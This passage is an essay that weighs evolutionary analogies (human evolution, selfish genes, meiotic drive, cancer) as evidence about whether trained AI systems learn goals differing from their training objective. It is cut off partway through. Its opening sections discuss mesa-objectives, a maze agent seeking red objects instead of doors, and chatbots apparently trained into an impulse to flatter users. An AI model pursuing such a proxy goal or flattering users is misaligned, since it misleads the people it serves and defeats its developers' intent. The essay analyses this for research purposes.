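# Selfish genes, cancer and insect policing as evidence about the goals AI systems learn

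## The argument from evolution and the attempt to add more cases

The argument from evolution uses evidence from biology to argue about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). Natural selection shaped humans by a single standard, success in passing on genes, yet people want many things besides descendants, and some use contraception to avoid having any. Many writers on AI safety, the field that studies how to prevent AI systems from causing harm, infer that developers may similarly train a system to score well on one measure and end up with a system that pursues something else.

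The argument from evolution starts from one case, human evolution. Some writers add three more from biology, which are stretches of DNA that spread at the expense of the animal that carries them, cancer, and worker insects that lay their own eggs against the interest of the colony. It is not obvious that these cases strengthen the inference, because several may share a cause, lineages that failed badly enough left no descendants to study, and training a neural network may not belong in the same class as any of them.

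### Natural selection and gradient descent

Natural selection occurs when individuals have heritable differences that affect how many offspring they leave. Variants that leave more offspring become more common, so the population changes over many generations without any foresight. Biologists measure success by inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly the number of copies of an organism's genes that it passes on through its own offspring or helps its relatives pass on.

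Selection can produce useful behaviour in an animal that has no idea what the behaviour is for. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who work on AI risk at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, give the example of squirrels in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Ancestral squirrels with a slight tendency to hide nuts survived more winters than those without it, and over time the tendency became a compulsion. A squirrel that understood winter, scarcity and reproduction could plan its stores better, but that takes a sophisticated brain, and squirrels had to survive winter without one. The compulsion is not very efficient. Yudkowsky and Soares mention a handful of studies in which squirrels failed to recover more than 70 percent of the nuts they hid.

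Developers of neural networks rely on a different procedure, gradient descent. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights, which run into the billions in large models. The weights start out random. At each step the training software runs the network on some examples and computes a loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse. It then works out, for every weight, how much the loss would change if that weight alone moved slightly, and shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

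new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the loss for that weight)

Course notes from Boston University, *NN I*, compare training a network to being lost in foggy mountains. The walker cannot see the valley, so they take a few steps where the ground falls most steeply, then look around again. After a great many small adjustments like these steps, a random network becomes a capable one. In reinforcement learning, which trains with rewards, the adjustments make actions that earned more reward more likely.

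*Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, also from the supplement, describes a difference between natural selection and gradient descent that Yudkowsky and Soares consider important. Natural selection had to fit everything it built into a genome of about 750 megabytes, from which a whole brain then grew, whereas gradient descent adjusts every parameter of the network directly. Critics who reject evolution as a guide to AI emphasize differences like this one. The argument depends on a narrower resemblance, which is that nobody writes a goal into the result of either process, and both preserve whatever internal mechanism happened to produce behaviour that scored well.

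### Training objective and learned goal

The training objective is the quantity that a training process scores and improves, such as prediction accuracy or reward. The learned goal is what the trained system pursues. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) draws this distinction using the terms "base objective" and "mesa-objective". "Mesa-objective" is narrower than "learned goal" because it applies only to networks that search among possible plans or outputs and choose those that score well on a criterion contained in the network itself. Many trained systems do not search in this way. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because its designer searched for something that would, but the cap is not pursuing anything. Hubinger and colleagues think that image classifiers are generally like the cap.

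They illustrate the distinction with a thought experiment. An agent learns to navigate mazes and receives a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. Every door in the training mazes happens to be red, so an agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things earn identical rewards, and nobody can tell from the training record which goal an agent has learned. In a new maze where the doors are blue and some other objects are red, the door-seeker walks to a door, while the other agent navigates just as competently to a red object. The second agent still has its navigation skill in the new maze but doesn't pursue the intended goal.

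### The argument from human evolution

Hubinger and colleagues bring in evolution to show that the same split can occur outside machine learning. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. Natural selection shaped humans according to inclusive genetic fitness.
2. Humans do not pursue inclusive genetic fitness. They pursue food, sex, friendship and much else that used to go along with it.
3. Training a neural network resembles natural selection in whatever respect brought about that mismatch.
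4. Therefore a trained network is liable to pursue something other than its training objective.

The argument depends most on its third premise, which short versions tend to leave out. The essay *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* gives a commonly repeated form of the argument without this premise. It calls the first premise technically incorrect and the second misleading.

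In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues call the comparison an "evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)", and add that they do not expect it to hold up under intense scrutiny. An existence proof needs only one case. If selection for one thing has once produced a creature that pursues another, we know that this can happen, but not how often.

Yudkowsky and Soares draw a much stronger conclusion from evolution. In the fourth chapter of their book, "You Don't Get What You Train For", they conclude that developers will almost certainly fail to give AI systems drives that stay aligned with human well-being outside training, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). Their main example is sugar. Prehistoric people who sought out energy-rich food were more likely to survive, but selection favoured a liking for the taste of sugar rather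 than a desire for energy itself. Their descendants later invented sucralose, which is sweet but provides no energy. On the podcast *Clearer Thinking*, Soares emphasises the role of technology, saying that a small gap between what people pursued and what was good for them became a big one once they could manufacture Oreos and Doritos.

The example relies on a claim about mechanism, that a blind process tends to find a crude stand-in for the objective first because the stand-in is usually easier to find. Yudkowsky and Soares apply this to chatbots. Training often reinforced chatbots for flattering users, and they seem to have acquired something like an impulse to flatter. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the training data fit "do what's genuinely helpful" and "do what makes the human say you're being helpful" equally well, which is the same problem as with the red doors. Researchers can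 test the claim about stand-ins on trained models without mentioning evolution, so the biological part of the argument is worth including only if it adds something to such tests.

### Why one case is weak support

The argument from evolution is an argument from analogy. In this kind of argument, two things are known to be alike in some ways and one has a further feature, so the other probably has it too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an example in which the analogy provides very weak support. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might be inhabited because, like Earth, they orbit the sun, receive its light and turn on an axis. Reid knew of only one inhabited planet, so he could not check which of Earth's features were relevant to its being inhabited.

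The human case has the same problem. Humans have language and culture, their technology changes much faster than their genes, and their brains grow from a small genome. Any of these might be necessary for the mismatch between human desires and fitness, and not all of them have a counterpart in training. Yudkowsky and Soares think that if evolution ran again from around the jellyfish stage, it would almost certainly turn out differently, and they caution against generic biological analogies. They are arguing against people who hope to recreate human kindness in AI by imitating the conditions in which it evolved, but their point also means that the human case is only one outcome from what may be a very wide range.

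We can learn little from one case about how often processes of the relevant kind produce mismatched goals. Suppose they do so in an unknown fraction *p* of cases, and that every value of *p* between 0 and 1 initially seems equally likely. After one observed mismatch, the average estimate of *p* is 2/3, but the central 95 percent range runs from about 0.16 to 0.99. Four mismatches in four cases would raise the estimate to 5/6 and the bottom of the range to about 0.48. This gain explains the appeal of finding more cases, but it holds only if the cases are independent, belong to the same class as training, and were not picked because they showed a mismatch. The human case was picked for that reason, so it fails the last condition.

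Textbook guidelines on analogy support the same point. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several analogies that support one conclusion strengthen the case for it, but a similarity counts only if it is relevant to that conclusion. Its example of an irrelevant similarity compares swans with line segments. "Has the same colour as" among swans follows the same logical rules as "is congruent with" among line segments, but the fact that swans of the same colour tend to gather in groups gives no reason to expect congruent line segments to do so.

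### The conflict cases

The added biological cases are conflict cases, in which part of a system can gain by acting against the whole. Biologists call such parts selfish, or say that they cheat or defect. These words describe effects on reproduction, not intentions.

A selfish genetic element is a stretch of DNA that raises its own transmission even when this harms the organism or its other genes. Some elements copy themselves into new places in the genome. Others show drive, which means they are inherited by more than the expected half of the offspring. Drive is therefore one kind of selfish genetic element, and listing the two as separate cases counts it twice.

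Cancer begins when a line of cells escapes the normal limits on cell division. The cells multiply and use up nutrients at the expense of the rest of the body. Scientific American's *How Evolution Helps Us Understand Cancer and Control It* presents the disease to general readers as cheating within a cooperative society of cells.

Worker policing occurs in honey bees and some other social insects. The queen normally reproduces, but workers can lay eggs too, and other workers destroy those eggs or attack the workers that lay them. The usual name for this case refers to that response rather than to the defection that provokes it, the workers' egg-laying.

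None of these cases is quite like the human one. A person who uses contraception has desires that no longer match what would increase their genetic fitness, whereas a driving element has no desires and spreads because selection among genes favours it. The two are examples of one phenomenon only if we describe it fairly abstractly, as selection for one result producing something that works against that result.

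### The same cases as warning and as reassurance

Writers cite these cases for opposite purposes. Someone who expects trained systems to go wrong can point out that cancer still kills animals after hundreds of millions of years of selection for bodies whose cells cooperate, while someone more hopeful can point out that animals have survived despite cancer.

*Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes* (Scott and West, 2019) can be cited on both sides. Scott and West note considerable evidence that selfish genetic elements alter the behaviour of the individuals that carry them. But they conclude from a theoretical analysis that the majority interest within the genome generally prevails, and that even a large potential for conflict will often have a negligible effect on the individual.

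Honey bees can be used as evidence in the same two ways. Workers quickly remove eggs laid by other workers. This limits the selfishness that might be expected from the colony's fairly low relatedness, which results from the queen mating with many males. *Multicellularity in animals* compares this policing with the immune system's suppression of cancer, but suggests that neither kind of enforcement is likely to end conflict completely. *Principles of cooperation across systems* (Aktipis, 2015) adds that across cells, insect societies and human groups, cooperation on a larger scale requires increasingly sophisticated and resource-intensive ways to suppress cheaters. That finding is reassuring only if someone provides the resources.

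*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* counts even humans as a success, since by the number of gene copies they have done more than 10,000 times as well as a typical great ape species. It adds that if intelligence regularly led species to stop reproducing, archaeologists should have found the ruins of their cities. The commenter TekhneMakre objects that selection favours genes that increase their relative frequency, whatever happens to the total. For example, a gene might slightly raise the reproduction of its carriers while each copy slightly lowers the reproduction of every member of the species. The gene would spread to the whole population, even if the species then died out. The dispute is mainly about what natural selection optimises, and the first premise of the argument from evolution depends on the answer.

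### Three separate questions

Much of this disagreement eases when three questions are kept separate: how often parts act against the whole, how often the whole prevails when they do, and what either answer implies about a trained model.

How often defecting parts arise and how often they are suppressed are easy to confuse, because observers often see only the combined effect. Suppose that defecting parts arise at a rate *d*, and that suppressors (genes or behaviours that cancel the advantage of a defecting part) stop a share *s* of them. Harm to the whole then appears at the rate *d* × (1 − *s*). If a thousand defections arise and 99 percent are suppressed, ten get through, the same number as if ten arose and none were suppressed. A biologist who counts only the harm cannot distinguish these cases. The difference matters a great deal for AI, because the biological value of *s* reflects defences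 that selection built up over a very long time, and a newly trained model may contain nothing comparable.

On the third question, even exact values of *d* and *s* would describe only genes in genomes, cells in bodies and workers in colonies. To apply these values to a neural network, we would have to say what corresponds to the part and what to the whole. This would be fairly easy for AI systems that copied themselves with variation, and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) defend their warning about that prospect in *Reply to Boudry*. In ordinary training the weights do not reproduce, so anyone who cites the conflict cases also has to explain how a part of the network could gain other than by improving the training score.

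## Selfish genetic elements: when they spread and when they are suppressed

Selfish genetic elements can spread while harming the organisms that carry them. Sexual reproduction normally gives them few opportunities to do so. Biologists understand the exceptions well enough to identify what allows these elements to spread and what stops them.

### Fair meiosis

Most animals and plants carry two copies of each chromosome, one from each parent. Meiosis is the cell division that produces sperm and eggs, which carry only one copy each. A parent therefore passes on one of its two copies of a gene to each offspring, and each copy has a one-in-two chance of being the one passed on (Zanders 2022, *What can we learn from selfish loci that break Mendel’s law?*). When this rule, Mendel's law of segregation, holds, a gene generally spreads only if it helps its carriers or their relatives to reproduce.

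Meiotic drive works differently in males and females. In males, all four cells produced by meiosis become sperm, so a gene can gain by disabling the sperm that lack it. In females, only one of the four becomes an egg, so a gene can gain by getting into that cell. *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive* (Presgraves, Dawe and colleagues, 2026) describes a maize chromosome called Ab10 that does this. Ab10 encodes motor proteins that pull it quickly towards the end of the dividing cell, and plants with one copy pass it to about 70 to 83 percent of their offspring instead of the expected half. Plants with two copies produce fewer seeds and less viable pollen, which helps explain why only about 6 percent of maize lines carry it.

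According to Ågren and Clark (2018), *Selfish genetic elements*, selfish elements also depend on sex between unrelated individuals. In a lineage that never mixes its genes with others, a harmful element cannot spread to other lineages, and its own lineage tends to lose out to competitors without the element. Mixing lets the element move into new lineages before this happens. Ordinary AI training has no such mixing.

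### A killer and its antidote

The t haplotype of the house mouse is a block of linked genes that covers about a third of chromosome 17. It drives only in males. A male with one t chromosome and one ordinary chromosome makes equal numbers of sperm of each kind, and the bias arises afterwards, in three steps:

1. Early in sperm production, several genes on the t haplotype make products that reach all of the male's developing sperm. They overactivate SMOK, an enzyme involved in the beating of the sperm's tail, and this impairs swimming.
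2. Later, another gene on the t haplotype makes an altered form of the same enzyme. This altered form stays inside the sperm that carry the gene, where it partly restores swimming. *The Nucleoside Diphosphate Kinase Gene Nme3 Acts as Quantitative Trait Locus* describes this rescue as exclusive to t sperm.
3. The ordinary sperm move vigorously but make little forward progress, as *Bypassing Mendel’s First Law* reports, so most of the sperm that reach an egg carry the t haplotype.

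The male ends up passing the t haplotype to between 90 and 100 percent of his offspring.

The killer genes and the antidote gene have to stay together. Chromosomes normally exchange segments during meiosis, and an exchange could produce a chromosome with the killers but no antidote, which would disable the sperm that carried it. *Novel patterns of expression and recruitment of new genes on the t-haplotype* calls such a chromosome a suicide chromosome. The t haplotype has several inversions, long stretches of DNA that run in the reverse direction, and these block the exchange.

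The same inversions make it hard for selection to remove harmful mutations from the block. Most t haplotypes have picked up mutations that kill any embryo with two copies of the same variant. *Polyandry blocks gene drive in a wild house mouse population* estimates that a female carrier who mates only with a male carrier loses about 40 percent of her litter, because half of her eggs and nearly all of the sperm that fertilise them carry the t haplotype. Matings between carriers become more common as the haplotype does, which limits its spread. Presgraves and colleagues put the share of carriers in wild populations at anywhere from 0 to about 30 percent.

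### The P element's invasion of fruit flies

A transposable element spreads differently, by adding copies of itself within a genome. The P element of fruit flies encodes an enzyme, transposase, that cuts the element out of a chromosome and inserts it somewhere else. The cell may then repair the cut by copying a matching piece of DNA that still contains the element, which restores the element at the old site. An element with copies on several chromosomes will reach most offspring even though each chromosome is inherited in the normal Mendelian way.

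The P element entered the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* from another species during the twentieth century. Geneticists could detect the invasion because they had kept laboratory stocks from before it. When males with P elements mated with females from stocks without them, the offspring could have high mutation rates, rearranged chromosomes and shrunken gonads, and some were sterile (Paulouskaya, Romero-Soriano and colleagues, 2022, *Levels of P-element-induced hybrid dysgenesis in Drosophila simulans*). Biologists call this hybrid dysgenesis. Uncontrolled transposase appears to cause it by breaking the DNA of developing egg and sperm cells until the cells die.

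Which parent carries the element matters because mothers supply the main defence against it. Females whose genomes have adapted to the P element load their eggs with piRNAs, short strands of RNA that match the element's sequence and silence it. Cells make piRNAs from clusters in the genome where pieces of transposable elements have accumulated, so a P element that lands in a cluster can become a template for the piRNAs that silence it.

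The P element then invaded a second species, *Drosophila simulans*, where it became common only in the 2000s, so Paulouskaya and colleagues could study flies from early in the invasion. They mated females from 28 lines, descended from flies caught in Georgia, USA, in 2009, with males that had active P elements. The share of daughters with abnormal ovaries ranged from 20 to 93 percent across the lines. The researchers expected the resistant lines to have more piRNAs that matched the element, but they found no such relationship when they sequenced small RNAs from 12 of the lines. Flies from late in the invasion did have both strong resistance and abundant matching piRNAs. The early resistance must have had some other source, possibly tolerance of the damage rather than a block on the element.

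A silenced element stays in the genome. Ågren and Clark report that silenced copies can take millions of years to mutate away, and that transposable elements make up 30 to 80 percent of the genome in many animals and plants. These elements have spread very successfully, but most copies no longer move, so they do much less harm today than their number might suggest.

### Dox and its suppressor

The conflict over *Dox*, a gene on the X chromosome of *Drosophila simulans*, is closer to the cases Scott and West had in mind. A male fly has one X chromosome and one Y, and sperm with the X produce daughters. *Dox* disrupts the development of sperm with the Y. When *Dox* is not suppressed, more than 80 percent of a male's offspring are daughters, all of which inherit his X.

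Most other genes lose from this arrangement. The male has fewer working sperm, and females come to outnumber males. Every offspring has one father and one mother, so when males are scarce the average male leaves more offspring than the average female. Genes outside the sex chromosomes pass equally to sons and daughters, so one that restores the missing sons leaves more copies of itself.

*Nmy*, short for "not much yang", is a gene of this kind. Tao, Masly and colleagues (2007), in *A sex-ratio Meiotic Drive System in Drosophila simulans. I*, traced it to a copy of the distorter that had landed on another chromosome. Tao, Araripe and colleagues (2007) identified the distorter as *Dox* in the companion paper, *A sex-ratio Meiotic Drive System in Drosophila simulans. II*. *Nmy* contains two nearly identical sequences that run in opposite directions, so its RNA folds back on itself into a hairpin.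 The cell's enzymes cut the hairpin into pieces about 21 letters long. These pieces match the RNA made from *Dox*, and the cell uses them to silence *Dox*.

Vedanayagam, Herbette and colleagues (2023), in *Essential and recurrent roles for hairpin RNAs*, tested the suppressor by deleting it. Males without *Nmy* were fertile, but at 18°C about 90 percent of their offspring were daughters. Roughly half of their developing sperm had misshapen nuclei, and labelling the sex chromosomes showed that these were the sperm with a Y. Giving the flies a wild X chromosome that had lost genes of the *Dox* family restored a normal sex ratio, which shows that they need the suppressor only because they carry the driver.

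Deleting a related suppressor, *Tmy*, had a more drastic effect, making every male in the tested strain sterile. Here too, an X chromosome without certain *Dox*-family genes could restore fertility. A strain can thus come to depend on its suppressors to breed. The conflict is also recent and ongoing. Presgraves and colleagues report about 18 duplicate *Dox*-like genes across *D. simulans* and its two closest relatives, a group about 250,000 years old, and none in species outside that group.

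### The parliament of genes

In 1971 the biologist Egbert Leigh proposed a general reason to expect suppressors. A selfish element reduces the reproduction of most of the other genes in the organism, so selection favours variants of any of those genes that suppress it. These genes will probably prevail because they greatly outnumber the element, and each is another place where a suppressing mutation might arise. Leigh called them the "parliament of genes".

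Scott and West turned this argument into a model. They consider a distorter, a gene that gains by shifting some trait of the organism away from the value that would maximise the organism's reproduction. The model has four main quantities:

- *k* is the strength of the distorter, or how far it shifts the trait.
- *t* is its transmission advantage. A carrier with one copy passes the distorter to (1 + *t*)/2 of its offspring, so *t* = 0 is fair inheritance and *t* = 1 means that every offspring receives it.
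- *c*<sub>trait</sub> is the fraction of its offspring that a carrier loses because of the shift. Both *t* and *c*<sub>trait</sub> rise with *k*.
- *c*<sub>sup</sub> is the fraction that a carrier loses by running a suppressor. It does not depend on *k*, since silencing a gene costs about the same whatever the gene would have done.

A rare distorter nearly always sits opposite an ordinary copy. Its carrier leaves 1 − *c*<sub>trait</sub> offspring for every one that a normal individual leaves, and (1 + *t*)/2 of them inherit the distorter instead of half. The distorter's frequency therefore changes by a factor of (1 − *c*<sub>trait</sub>)(1 + *t*) per generation. It spreads when this factor is greater than 1, which simplifies to

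*c*<sub>trait</sub> < *t*(1 − *c*<sub>trait</sub>)

The left side is what the distorter loses through its carriers' lower reproduction, and the right side is what it gains through biased inheritance. Once it has spread through the population, everyone pays *c*<sub>trait</sub> except individuals with a working suppressor, who pay *c*<sub>sup</sub> instead. A suppressor therefore spreads when

*c*<sub>sup</sub> < *c*<sub>trait</sub>

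In one of their examples, Scott and West set *t* = 0.87*k*, *c*<sub>trait</sub> = 0.9*k*<sup>1.5</sup> and *c*<sub>sup</sub> = 0.15. Three strengths then give three different outcomes:

| Strength *k* | *t* | Cost *c*<sub>trait</sub> | Gain *t*(1 − *c*<sub>trait</sub>) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.174 | 0.080 | 0.160 | The distorter spreads, and no suppressor follows |
| 0.4 | 0.348 | 0.228 | 0.269 | The distorter spreads, then a suppressor does |
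| 0.6 | 0.522 | 0.418 | 0.304 | The distorter never spreads |

The weak distorter reduces its carriers' offspring by 8 percent, less than the 15 percent reduction from suppression, so it stays. The distorter with *k* = 0.4 reduces them by about 23 percent, so selection favors a suppressor. The switch happens at a *k* of about 0.30, where *c*<sub>trait</sub> reaches 0.15. Above about 0.47, the distorter is too harmful to spread even without a suppressor.

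In the model, if the suppressor is active only in individuals with the distorter, its spread eventually eliminates the distorter, because suppression lowers the fitness of the distorter's carriers and the distorter no longer gets extra transmission to make up for it. If the suppressor is always active, the distorter has no effect and may persist unexpressed.

A 15 percent reduction in fitness from suppression is high. Scott and West expect silencing one gene to reduce fitness only slightly, and they give *Nmy* as an example. If the reduction were 1 percent, the boundary would fall to a distortion strength of about 0.05, and only distorters that reduce their carriers' offspring by less than 1 percent could escape suppression.

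Distorters also evolve. A slightly stronger version replaces a weaker one as long as its extra transmission outweighs the extra loss of fitness in its carriers. With the numbers in the example, distortion stops increasing at a strength of about 0.30, just short of the boundary. If suppressors reduce their carriers' fitness less, distortion evolves well past the boundary, so selection for stronger distortion ends up favouring suppressors. Scott and West found the same general pattern when they modelled a driving X chromosome, a gene for helping that is active only when it comes from the mother, and a bacterial gene on a mobile piece of DNA.

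### How much distortion remains over time

So far the model assumes that a suitable suppressor turns up quickly. Scott and West relax this assumption by letting new distorters and suppressors arise by mutation at different places in the genome. A trait is then distorted by *k* while the population waits for a suppressor, and returns to normal until the next distorter appears. If each change spreads quickly compared with the wait for new mutations, the average distortion is

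*kθρ*<sub>D</sub> / ((1 − *θ*)*ρ*<sub>S</sub>)

Here *θ* is the fraction of genes that would gain from the distortion, a group that Leigh called a cabal, and the remaining 1 − *θ* would lose from it. *ρ*<sub>D</sub> is the chance per generation that a given location in the cabal produces a new distorter, and *ρ*<sub>S</sub> is the chance that a given location in the rest of the genome produces a suppressor. A larger genome produces proportionally more of both, so its size cancels out.

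Scott and West estimate that *θ* is about 0.001 for the Y chromosome of *D. melanogaster*, whose genes would gain from an excess of sons. The average for the mobile DNA of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* is about 0.036. In human females, the X chromosomes and the genes outside the nucleus, which would gain from an excess of daughters, have a combined *θ* of about 0.04. If distorters and suppressors arise equally easily, these values imply that a trait is distorted about 0.1 to 4 percent of the time.

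The ratio of the mutation rates for distorters and suppressors matters as much as *θ* and is much harder to measure. If distorters arose by mutation ten times as often as suppressors, the upper figure would be about 42 percent. Scott and West think that elaborate distorters, at least, should be hard to produce by mutation, and that suppressors will usually arise before several distorters can accumulate.

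Observations of flies fit the model reasonably well. Wild populations of *D. simulans* with stronger distortion of the sex ratio also tend to have stronger suppression. Suppression also evolved in laboratory populations of two *Drosophila* species with a driving X. Suppressors can spread very quickly. Scott and West mention one that spread through a whole population in about five generations, though it acted against another kind of sex-ratio distorter.

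### Drivers outside the model

Many of the best-known selfish elements are not distorters in Scott and West's sense. *Segregation Distorter* (*SD*) in *D. melanogaster* encodes a faulty protein that disables sperm carrying a sensitive stretch of DNA on the matching chromosome. *SD* gains by removing rival sperm, and changing the fly's body, behaviour or sex ratio would not help it further. If *SD* makes its carriers less fertile, it suffers along with every other gene, so selection on *SD* itself favours a version that does less damage. There is also no fixed cabal of genes, because a driver of this kind could arise almost anywhere in the genome. Transposable elements fall outside the model for similar reasons, and the same reasoning excludes the t haplotype.

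Scott and West's reassuring result therefore applies to only some selfish genetic elements. They concluded that organisms' traits should stay close to the values that are best for their reproduction, but their result doesn't show how much harm other selfish elements do. The lethal mutations on the t haplotype have persisted even though they harm the haplotype too.

*Mendel's First Law* describes a separate reason to expect resistance to drivers like *SD*, based on a result by the theorist Ilan Eshel about genes that alter the inheritance of other genes. A gene close to a driver on the same chromosome can gain by strengthening the drive, because the two are usually inherited together. Selection on genes that are inherited independently of the driver works against the bias. Most of a genome is inherited independently of any given driver, so this result also supports Leigh's conclusion. It suggests,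 too, that genes that strengthen the drive will be in the block that inversions keep linked to the driver.

### Drives that have lasted without suppressors

If harmful drivers usually lead to the evolution of suppressors, very old unsuppressed drivers should be rare. Price, Verspoor and Wedell (2019) contrast two X-chromosome drivers in *Ancient gene drives*. One, *Paris*, spread through populations of *D. simulans* in Africa and beyond over about two decades and produced a large excess of females. As the theory predicts, suppressors followed only years later and restored a normal sex ratio.

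The other driver, *SR*, occurs in *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, a woodland fly of western North America. Males with *SR* have only daughters. The inversions that hold it together are more than a million years old, and repeated large studies since the 1940s have found no suppressor. The frequency of *SR* is about 30 percent near the US-Mexico border and falls to zero in Canada, a pattern that has barely changed since the 1930s. Unlike the t haplotype, *SR* distorts the sex ratio, so it is the kind of element that the parliament of genes should control.

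Price and colleagues consider five explanations for why no suppressors of this driver have been found. The first is that researchers missed them, but they searched hardest in the populations where suppressors should be most common. The second is that the driver does too little harm to provoke suppression, but a shortage of males puts strong selection on the rest of the genome, and females with two copies of the driver have fewer than half as many offspring as other females. The third is that the species is bad at evolving suppressors, but a Colombian subspecies has completely suppressed a younger driver. The fourth is that the right mutation never occurred, which is hard to believe because the fly is abundant, has several generations a year and has had a million years to produce it.

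That leaves the possibility that *SR* has become almost impossible to suppress. The inversions lock together more than 2,100 genes. Price and colleagues suggest that early suppressors may have favoured new mutations inside this block that got around them. Suppressors that no longer worked but still reduced fitness would then have disappeared, leaving a driver too elaborate for a single new mutation to stop. But they also note that the parts of the driver that evolved to defeat vanished suppressors should decay once they have no use, which counts against this explanation. Nobody had identified the genes responsible for *SR* when they wrote, so the case for it rests mostly on the weakness of the other four explanations. If it is right, *ρ*<sub>S</sub> in Scott and West's formula has fallen close to zero, and the average distortion is no longer small, however few genes gain from it.

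The t haplotype raises the same puzzle. *Polyandry and the Decrease of a Selfish Genetic Element* gives its age as 1.5 to 2 million years, and Presgraves and colleagues know of no established suppressor, though they cite one study that may point to an exception. The *wtf* genes of fission yeasts, which poison spores that do not inherit them, are more than 100 million years old. They are weaker evidence against the parliament of genes, because some of them have known suppressors. The family has lasted partly because its genes move to new places in the genome, where they can drive again.

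Price and colleagues think the low fertility of females with two copies of *SR* helps prevent it from taking over, since such females become more common as it spreads. Females also often mate with several males, which holds *SR* back because a male that carries it destroys half of his own sperm and so competes poorly with other males' sperm. Females in northern populations mate with more males, and *SR* is rarer there. Like a suppressor, this mating behaviour limits the spread of *SR*, but it leaves the driver fully active in the males that carry it.

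### How often the genome prevails

Presgraves and colleagues argue that drive is considerably more common than biologists used to think, and transposable elements occur in nearly every animal, plant and fungus. Yet *Mendel's First Law* reports that inheritance is fair at most places in the genome in most of the sexual species studied. If defecting genes arise often but rarely make inheritance unfair for long, something must be stopping most of them. We can't tell from these cases what percentage suppressors stop, partly because biologists have mostly found the drivers that are easy to notice.

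The biologist Graham Bell considered the possibility that genomes are full of strong distorters that happen to balance one another, so that inheritance looks fair without the majority of genes having restored it. Eshel's result counts against this as a general account, because it implies that selection on most genes favours fairness. There is also direct evidence from *Nmy* that a suppressor, rather than a rival driver, restores fair inheritance.

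The rest of the genome therefore seems to suppress the selfish gene in most of these cases, at least where that gene would otherwise distort an important trait. Suppression usually evolves after the damage has begun, because a suppressor of *Dox* has no advantage until *Dox* is present. The delay can be a few generations or, as with *SR*, more than a million years. Until then, the main limit on a driver's spread may be the harm it does to its own carriers.

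## Cancer and worker policing: how bodies and colonies restrain their parts

Biologists do not know what share of selfish genes the rest of the genome suppresses, but they have better counts for cancer and for egg-laying by insect workers. Pathologists can examine animals that die in zoos, and entomologists can place workers' eggs in a nest and count how many survive.

### Why a body's cells cooperate

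An animal grows from one fertilised egg by repeated cell division, so all its cells start with the same genes. Only the germ cells, which produce eggs or sperm, have descendants in the next generation. A liver cell has none, but it helps keep the animal alive to reproduce, and the germ cells then pass on copies of the genes they share with it.

Hamilton's rule, named after the biologist W. D. Hamilton, gives the general condition under which selection favours giving up offspring to help relatives:

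*b* × *r*<sub>relative</sub> > *c* × *r*<sub>offspring</sub>

Here *b* is the number of extra relatives the help produces and *c* is the number of offspring the helper gives up. Relatedness, *r*, measures how likely two individuals are to share a gene by descent, relative to the population. Among the cells of one body, *r* is 1 on both sides of the rule, so it reduces to *b* > *c*. Selection favours a sterile cell if its help produces more copies of its genes than it could have produced alone. Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, concludes that the cells of the first multicellular organisms had no conflict to resolve.

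Mutation changes this, because every cell division can introduce copying errors. A mutation that first appears in a liver cell is missing from the germ cells, so the animal's offspring do not inherit it. It can become more common only if the cells that carry it divide faster or survive better than their neighbours. Most mutations have no such effect, and one is rarely enough to cause cancer. Dujon, Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more robust comparative oncology*, cite estimates of one to ten key mutations for human cancers and about four for cancers in dogs. As a line of cells accumulates these mutations, natural selection within the body favours cells that escape control. Bourke points out that this problem would have been negligible in the earliest bodies, which had few cells, and would have grown as bodies became larger.

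An ordinary tumour can grow to billions of cells, but they all die when the animal does, and none of their mutations pass to its young. A tumour in the next animal has to evolve from healthy cells again. Genes that help a body resist cancer do pass from parent to offspring, so defences can improve over millions of years.

This contrast depends on familiar animals developing from a single cell and keeping their germ cells separate from the rest of the body. *Multicellularity in animals* notes that many animals thrive without either feature. In those animals, a mutated body cell may be able to pass its mutation to the next generation.

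### How often animals die of cancer

Vincze, Colchero and colleagues (2021), in *Cancer risk across mammals*, used zoo records of 110,148 adult mammals from 191 species. Pathologists examined 11,840 of the animals after death and recorded a cancer only if they thought it had contributed to the death. The share of these deaths that involved cancer ranged from zero in 47 species to 57 percent in the kowari, a small Australian marsupial, and exceeded 10 percent in 41 species.

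Many of the zeros probably come from small samples, since nearly every species with more than 82 examined animals had at least one case. The two exceptions were the blackbuck, an antelope with no cancers in 196 examinations, and the Patagonian mara, a large rodent with none in 213. Even these species may get cancer, since a species with a true rate of 1 percent would have no cases in 213 examinations about one time in nine.

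Compton, Harris and colleagues (2023), in *Cancer Prevalence Across Vertebrates*, covered more kinds of animals and counted every tumour present at death, whether or not it had killed the animal. They had 16,049 examinations from 292 species at 99 zoos, aquariums and similar institutions. The average rates across species were:

| Group | Any tumour | Malignant tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Mammals | 15.3% | 9.8% |
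| Birds and reptiles | 6.4% | 4.3% |
| All species, including amphibians | 9.1% | 5.9% |

A few species with very high rates raise these averages. For example, 63 percent of ferrets had a tumour when they died. In the median species, only 3.2 percent of animals had a malignant tumour, according to the American Association for Cancer Research article *Why Elephants Don’t Get Cancer but Ferrets Do*.

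Zoo animals are an imperfect guide to wild ones. They eat different food, get less exercise and sometimes receive hormonal contraceptives, which can raise the risk of some cancers. Vincze and colleagues tested whether contraceptives explained the cancer rates in carnivores, the order with the highest rates. Zoos usually give contraceptives to females, but males and females had similar cancer rates. Old age in captivity does not explain the tumours either, except perhaps in amphibians, because Compton and colleagues found that most animals with tumours had died before reaching the average lifespan of their species. The surveys may also miss cases, since the examinations that Vincze and colleagues relied on were unlikely to detect early cancers or leukaemias.

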